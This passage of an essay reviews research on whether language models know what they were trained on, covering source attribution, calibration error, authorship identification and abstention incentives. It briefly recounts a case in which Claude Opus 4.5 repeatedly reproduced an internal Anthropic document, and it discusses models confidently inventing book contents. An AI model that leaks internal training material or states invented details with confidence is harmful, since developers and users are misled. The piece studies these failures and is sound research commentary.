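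That document may not have been a test file, because the string also appears in posts about the benchmark. A model could learn it from those posts without training on a single question. If a model is equally likely to recite the string after training on either source, the recitation doesn't help us tell which one it saw. Asking the model to complete an obscure question that the posts don't quote would be more informative.

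In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, published a long document about the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced it repeatedly, in largely the same words. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained the model on that document, though she said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate.

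The stable wording was good evidence even before the confirmation. GPT-4 once named the same two authors three times for a book it had invented, but it had to repeat only two surnames, which the title suggested. To repeat a document thousands of words long, a model must make the same choice at thousands of points, and an improvised text would normally begin to vary within a few sentences. Low randomness can also make a model repeat an invention, so a tester should vary the settings and the prompt before relying on such agreement.

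Secondhand exposure was an unlikely explanation too, because the document was internal and the public web had no reviews or quotations of it. Now that Weiss has published the text, a later model that recites it may have learned it from Anthropic's training documents, Weiss's post or the many pages that have quoted it since.

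## What models report about their own reading, and how well their confidence fits

When we ask a model whether it trained on a book, a correct "yes" can have several causes. The title may be familiar. The model may have learned that developers use Project Gutenberg and guess that its training data included *Pride and Prejudice*. Or its weights may hold some trace of training on the text. Only in the last case would we learn more from the answer than we could from a well-informed outsider.

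Philosophers say you have privileged access to your own hunger because you can know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that seemed to have similar access to its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. After writing a sentence, the model could correctly report the temperature. Further tests showed that its report depended on the sentence's style, not on the setting itself, and a different model could infer the temperature from the same text. A model's report about what it has read could also be right because the model inferred the answer from its own output.

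### Asking about books and authors

Source Library asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite about 1,000 books drawn at random from the 16,871 it had scanned and converted to text. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether they had encountered each book in training, and were told to distinguish knowing of a book from having seen its text. Source Library also asked them for a sentence from each book's opening, or the word "unknown".

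Haiku reliably answered "no" for books the library had identified as obscure, and "unsure" where it might have invented something. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered "yes" to almost everything and made up openings, including one for Drebbel's treatise. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older but larger Google model, declined in cases where Flash Lite made something up. Whether a model answers "yes" therefore depends a great deal on how readily it declines.

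Haiku's answers are more useful, but the survey can't show that Haiku distinguishes books it has read from books it has only read about. The library did not know what either model had trained on, so it judged the answers by how obscure the books were. A model that answered "no" to every obscure-looking title would have done just as well. A more revealing test would use a much-reviewed book whose text was missing from the training data, but the library had no way to identify one.

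The library's own analysis did not distinguish reading a book from reading about it either. It combined the models' answers with evidence from twelve catalogues, such as whether the book had been translated into English, to estimate whether AI models had been exposed to a book in any way. It concluded that they had not been exposed to about 43% of the library's books. The catalogue evidence alone matched the final classification for 88% of books, so the models' answers changed little.

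The library's continuation test can't settle the question either, because it barely separated known books from unknown ones. The survey is small, AI-assisted and not peer-reviewed, so I would treat the contrast between the two models as an anecdote worth following up.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, provide stronger evidence that a model's reported familiarity is informative. They gave models a single anonymous text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Separately, they gave the models only a name or username and asked for a familiarity rating from 0 to 3. One set of texts was about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, which had never made the reviews or the reviewers' names public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and for none by people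 it rated 0.

The ratings predicted success better than other measures of exposure did. On Reddit, Claude Opus 5.5's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from the rest with a score of 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The accounts' posting activity over the previous year scored 0.78. For the conference reviewers, the best outside measure was how often a person's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in an open training corpus. Its correlation with Fable's success was only 0.31, and counts of papers and citations did worse.

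It is less clear what the ratings measure. A model should need training on someone's writing to recognize their prose, but it can also work out an author from the subject, and it could learn who works on a subject entirely from other people's writing. For each of 34 recent papers, the researchers gave five topic keywords to Opus 5.5 and asked it to name two people working on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers. The figure was 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% when the researchers supplied the full text and asked who wrote it.

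Opus 5.5 also often rated people as familiar when it couldn't recognize their writing. In a test on 565 Reddit accounts, it rated 385 as familiar but had identified only 166 of those from real comments. The researchers then asked it to write comments in each account's style and checked whether it could name the account from its own imitation. It could for 45% of the 166, but for only 4% of the other 219. The model had apparently learned many of these usernames without learning much about the accounts' writing styles, though some comments may have been too short to attribute to anyone. If books work the same way, a high rating for *Harbour Dues at Wexmouth* would suggest that the model can say something about Pell, but it wouldn't show whether the model had trained on the monograph.

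### How a model reports where an answer came from

A model's report of what it read in training is hard to study because nobody outside the developer can check it. It is easier to study a model's reports of whether it used the prompt or its weights to answer a question.

*Context or Knowledge* tests three explanations of how a model produces such a report. The model may check the document again for the answer. It may judge whether the answer agrees with what it learned in training. Or it may use a trace left from when it produced the answer.

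The trace of reading a text would be in the key-value cache. As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend on all the preceding text, so the word "Paris" produces different numbers after a sentence about France than after one about snow. Researchers can edit the cache in the middle of a conversation without changing the words.

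The experiment tested four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 155 simple facts. In one version, a model read the false sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo" and a question about France's capital, and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then either deleted the sentence from the cache or replaced it with one about Canada, and asked the model whether its answer had come from the document ("context") or its own knowledge ("knowledge"). Every model reported "context" every time, even though it could quote the replacement sentence, so the models were not simply checking the document again.

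The researchers took two conversations in which a model gave the same answer to the same question after reading different documents. They copied the cache for the question and answer from one conversation into the other. In every case, the model's report then matched the conversation the cache came from. Since neither the answer nor the document had changed, the model cannot have been deciding only by comparing the answer with what it had learned. In the two smaller models, the researchers could also reverse nearly every report by adding or subtracting a particular direction in the cache, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

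These results suggest that a source report can depend on how the model produced its answer. They don't show that such reports are usually right, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the original report matched what they expected. The trace may also record that a supporting document was available, rather than that the model relied on it. When the document read "The capital of France is Paris", the models answered "Paris" and reported "context", although they could have given that answer without the document.

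The trace also lasts for only one conversation. The cache that a model builds while training on Pell's monograph is discarded, and only the change to the weights remains. When a user later asks about Pell with no document in the prompt, the new cache can show at most that the answer came from the weights.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* looks for the same distinction in a model's internal activity. The researchers took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply each name without the passage. They removed from the passages the names it could supply, so that it had to recall them, and left in the names it couldn't, so that it had to read them. Probes of the model's activity then distinguished recalled names from read ones, scoring up to 0.96 out of 1. Classifiers given only the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so differences in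 wording explain only part of the result. When a model relied on the wrong source, error rates rose by up to 70%, though models also made errors when they relied on the right one.

Models can also fail to identify what they wrote themselves. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people must remember whether they saw a word or imagined it. Six open models were given word pairs. In some pairs the user supplied both words, and in others the model made up the second. The models then had to report where each second word came from.

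When asked immediately, all six models recognized their own words every time. When asked after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, without feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, most of which they credited to the user. With feedback, both figures were about 57%, not far above chance. In these delayed tests, confidence varied mostly by model, and accuracy did not predict it once the researchers controlled for other factors.

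The experiments on the prompt and the weights and the one on the model and the user all concern sources that leave evidence in the conversation. None compares a source text with descriptions of it.

### Calibration and what an average can hide

If a model cannot report how it learned about a book, it might still report how likely its answers are to be right. A user who wants to know why Wexmouth's recorded income fell may not care whether the model learned the reason from Pell or from a reviewer, as long as the model is well calibrated, meaning that four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

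The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, calculate it by sorting a model's answers into *M* bins according to stated confidence, then comparing confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of questions and *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*. The accuracy accₘ is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and confₘ is the model's average stated confidence in those answers. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0.

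A low calibration error can hide the weakness we would expect from secondhand exposure. In an invented example, a model knows a set of novels only from descriptions and states a confidence of 0.8 in every answer. Of the questions, 80% concern the plot, which reviewers cover well, and 20% concern small details, which they mostly leave out.

| Questions | Share | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
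|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Detail | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Every answer falls into the same confidence bin, so the expected calibration error is just 0.12. But a user who asks only about details will get a wrong answer four times in five, each stated with 80% confidence.

The measure can even fail to detect the problem. If the model answered 95% of the plot questions correctly, its overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. The calibration error would be zero because underconfidence about the plot would exactly cancel overconfidence about the details, but the gap on details would still be 0.60. Anyone testing a model's knowledge of books should therefore report calibration separately for each kind of question.

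Models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks including trivia, logic and reading comprehension. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. Most models were underconfident on easy tests and overconfident on hard ones, a pattern psychologists have long known in people. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes only slightly with difficulty, so accuracy falls further than confidence as questions get harder.

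One of the study's tests varied the difficulty while keeping the subject the same. The model had to guess how old a person would be at death, given the person's sex and current age, and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Models trained to reason at length did much better on the test as a whole, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. Questions about a footnote in chapter 7 are hard in a similar sense, so models might be overconfident there too, although the study included no questions about books.

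Some newer models tend to be underconfident. In the difficult authorship study, Fable 5.2's stated confidence on the publicly available texts averaged 17%, but it was right 27% of the time. When its confidence was 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest average stated confidence of the models tested and performed very poorly. A user therefore can't take a rule about how far to trust one model's stated confidence and apply it to another model.

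### Partial knowledge

Partial knowledge of a book, such as a thesis learned from reviews, may be more dangerous than no knowledge because it gives a model plenty to build an answer from. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), supports this idea. It compares models' confidence under several kinds of limitation, including partly degraded memory, shortened reasoning and answering from supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence. Partial or outdated memory produced substantially more overconfidence than either complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence.

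This fits the familiarity-signal account, which predicts that answers will be most misleading about books that the training data mentions but hardly describes. But the finding is not specific to secondhand exposure. A model that trained once on the whole monograph may also retain only parts of it, and could be overconfident for the same reason. Secondhand knowledge can also be outdated. If Pell withdrew the thesis in a second edition, a model trained on reviews of the first would have complete and consistent evidence for a position that Pell no longer held.

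To avoid this kind of overconfidence, a model would need some way to tell how much it knows about a subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented diaries. Each diarist wrote one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document headed with the diarist's name and a number. The researchers fine-tuned models on all the entries and on examples of reciting everything a given diarist had written. They then asked for the complete diaries of diarists who weren't in those examples. To succeed, a model had to recall every entry exactly and stop after the last one.

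Small models tended to recite a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. With enough parameters and training data, all three families of models began to recite the right number. Diaries with eight entries were no harder than diaries with one, but the models did much better when the researchers put all of a person's entries into one document. The Flan-T5 family was nearly perfect in that arrangement and poor when the entries were in separate documents, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

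When a model's knowledge of a book comes from forty reviews, that knowledge is also spread over many documents, so its extent may be harder for the model to judge than if it came from a single text. The comparison is limited because diary entries do not overlap, while reviews repeat one another, and each entry carried a label that no reviewer would provide. The models also had at most about 3 billion parameters and had been trained on this exact task. The experiment shows that a model can learn to judge how much it knows about something, but it does not show that ordinary training teaches a model to judge how much it knows about Pell.

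### Whether confidence belongs to the individual model

Suppose one model was trained on Pell's monograph and another only on reviews of it, and a user asks both how Pell converted the port's tonnage figures. Their stated confidence helps the user only if the first model is more confident than the second. That requires each model to assess its own knowledge, and two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether models do this.

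Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the replies with the models' performance. One benchmark was SQuAD, a reading test whose passages they removed so that models had to answer from memory. On the factual benchmarks, models largely agreed about which questions were hard. They differed mainly in how hard a question had to seem before they said they couldn't answer it.

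The central test compared models in pairs. If one model claims it can answer a question and another claims it can't, the first should do better on that question. The average correlation on SQuAD was only 0.037 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared models of similar overall accuracy. They also read the replies in mathematics, which had seemed to be an exception, and found that models trained to reason were often solving the problem before stating whether they could.

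They also asked a few representative models the same confidence question 20 times and compared the results with a simple average of all the models' single judgements. The average usually predicted a model's success better than the model's own replies did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the scores were 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for the model's own replies. For GPT-4o, they were close, at 0.751 and 0.731.

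Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked at internal activity instead of stated confidence. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activity or a different model's activity on the same question. Over all questions, the model's own activity gave little or no advantage. But they tested three models, and the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On those questions, a probe that had learned to predict the other model's success would also appear to predict the first model's.

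When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where the two models differed, a model's own activity predicted its success better than the other model's activity did in every factual comparison, by about 5%. Mathematics showed no such advantage. The advantage grew in the models' later layers, which the researchers think reflects the models retrieving facts from memory.

The two results are compatible, since models may have a little information about what they can recall but fail to use it when they state their confidence. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, also from ICML, similarly hypothesizes that models already contain a weak form of self-evaluation, which later training connects to what they report. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that stated confidence was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy before such training,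 and that fine-tuning improved it substantially in all 10 models and on all 5 datasets. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes similar gains from rewarding accurate self-assessment during training. It also describes evidence that, without such training, even leading models mostly fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully.

A correlation near zero is hard to reconcile with the results for Fable 5.2, whose confident answers were nearly always right. Some of the difference may come from when the models stated their confidence. The fine-tuning study was designed so that confidence would reflect whether a model knows an answer, not whether it can check an answer it has already given. The authorship study asked for a name, the evidence for it and a confidence level together, so a model could base its confidence on the reasons it had just written out. The two studies also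 used different models and tasks.

For the tonnage question, the dispute matters more than either model's average calibration. If stated confidence mostly reflects a shared estimate of difficulty, both models will give about the same low figure for a technical question about a little-known book, and the user will not learn that one of them trained on the monograph. Similarly, in the authorship study, one model's rating of its familiarity with a person also helped predict whether a different model could identify that person's writing. The ratings must therefore depend partly on how well known the person is, which any model trained on the web could estimate.

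### Why tests reward guessing

Some overconfidence comes from how developers train and compare models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined the scoring rules of widely used benchmarks and found that most mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing is the better policy whenever *p* is above zero.

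*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that human ratings also push models toward sounding sure. Developers train chat models partly on these ratings, and raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one. When the question is about a book, this rewards a confident summary built from the title, especially if the rater hasn't read the book either.

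Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence target in their instructions, so that a model knows when to answer. A test can enforce a target *t* by giving one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. In the invented example about novels, answering a plot question would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. Answering a question about a detail would earn 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so the model should decline it.

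But the model in that example gives a confidence of 0.8 for both kinds of question. If it uses that figure to decide when to answer, it will answer everything and lose an average of 0.28 points per question. The scoring rule penalizes this mistake, which gives developers a reason to fix it, but the rule alone doesn't enable the model to identify which questions concern details that the reviewers left out.

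### Remedies when a model answers

The easiest remedy is for the user to ask separately about a text's existence, gist and wording, and to request a confidence level for each. A broad question such as "Do you know Pell's monograph?" can get the same "yes" whether the model knows only the title or the footnotes as well.

| Question | Least the model needs to have trained on |
|---|---|
| Does the monograph exist, and who wrote it? | A citation |
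| What does it argue? | A detailed review |
| Which sentence follows this one in chapter 5? | The text, or a quotation of that passage |

Asking about the author and the chapters separately keeps a correct answer about the author from making an invented chapter seem credible. Nobody seems to have tested whether separate questions also make models more accurate. The Source Library survey came closest. It asked models whether they knew a text and what its opening line was, and the result depended on the model. A model that rarely declines to answer may give three confident answers when asked three questions instead of one.

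Rewarding a model for abstaining requires the developer's help, but it has some experimental support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models with a reward for answering "I don't know" that lies between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off. The experiments included mathematics problems, where models often struggle with the calculation. With books, the model would have to detect that it has learned the thesis but not the details. Too large a reward could also teach it to decline all questions about obscure titles, including those it could answer correctly from reviews.

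Retrieving the text deals with the problem more directly, because the model no longer has to rely on its training data. In Hicke and colleagues' study, models wrote far fewer sentences that matched nothing in a novel when the novel was in the prompt, but they still made errors, especially with long books. A model can also ignore the document and answer from its weights. This kind of mismatch raised error rates in the probing study, and a user would have trouble noticing it in a fluent answer.

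A search tool may also retrieve descriptions of a text instead of the text itself. For Pell's monograph, it might find an abstract, two reviews and a bookseller's description, because the full text is not online. The model would then still be answering from descriptions, but ones in its prompt. If asked, it could accurately report that its answer came from the documents it was given, and the user might assume that those included the book. The tool should show whether it retrieved the source text or something about it, and which pages it retrieved.

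*The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, an ICML position paper, argues that as models train on more machine-generated text, their weights can no longer reliably show where a fact came from. It concludes that in factual settings, a system should make a claim only if it can identify accessible evidence that entails it, and should otherwise abstain. Ordinary retrieval adds documents to the prompt, but the model can still make claims that those documents don't support. The paper therefore proposes that one part of the system should generate text and a separate part should decide which factual claims to release, along with a measure of how many unsupported claims still get through.

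Such a rule would stop a model from inventing the contents of a nonexistent paper, but it would also stop many correct and useful answers. A model that has learned Pell's thesis from forty reviews could not state it unless the system had access to a document that did, even if the user wanted only a rough idea of the book and would have accepted an answer marked as coming from memory. The position paper was written with fields such as healthcare in mind, where losing such answers is easier to justify.

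The rule also depends on what counts as evidence. A later article stating that Pell exposed fraud would support that claim, so a checker could approve the error that the reviews introduced. For claims about what an author wrote, the system would have to require the author's own text and treat everything else only as evidence of what other people have written about it. Even then, no single passage could show that Pell never mentions smuggling. The system would need all 312 pages to check that.
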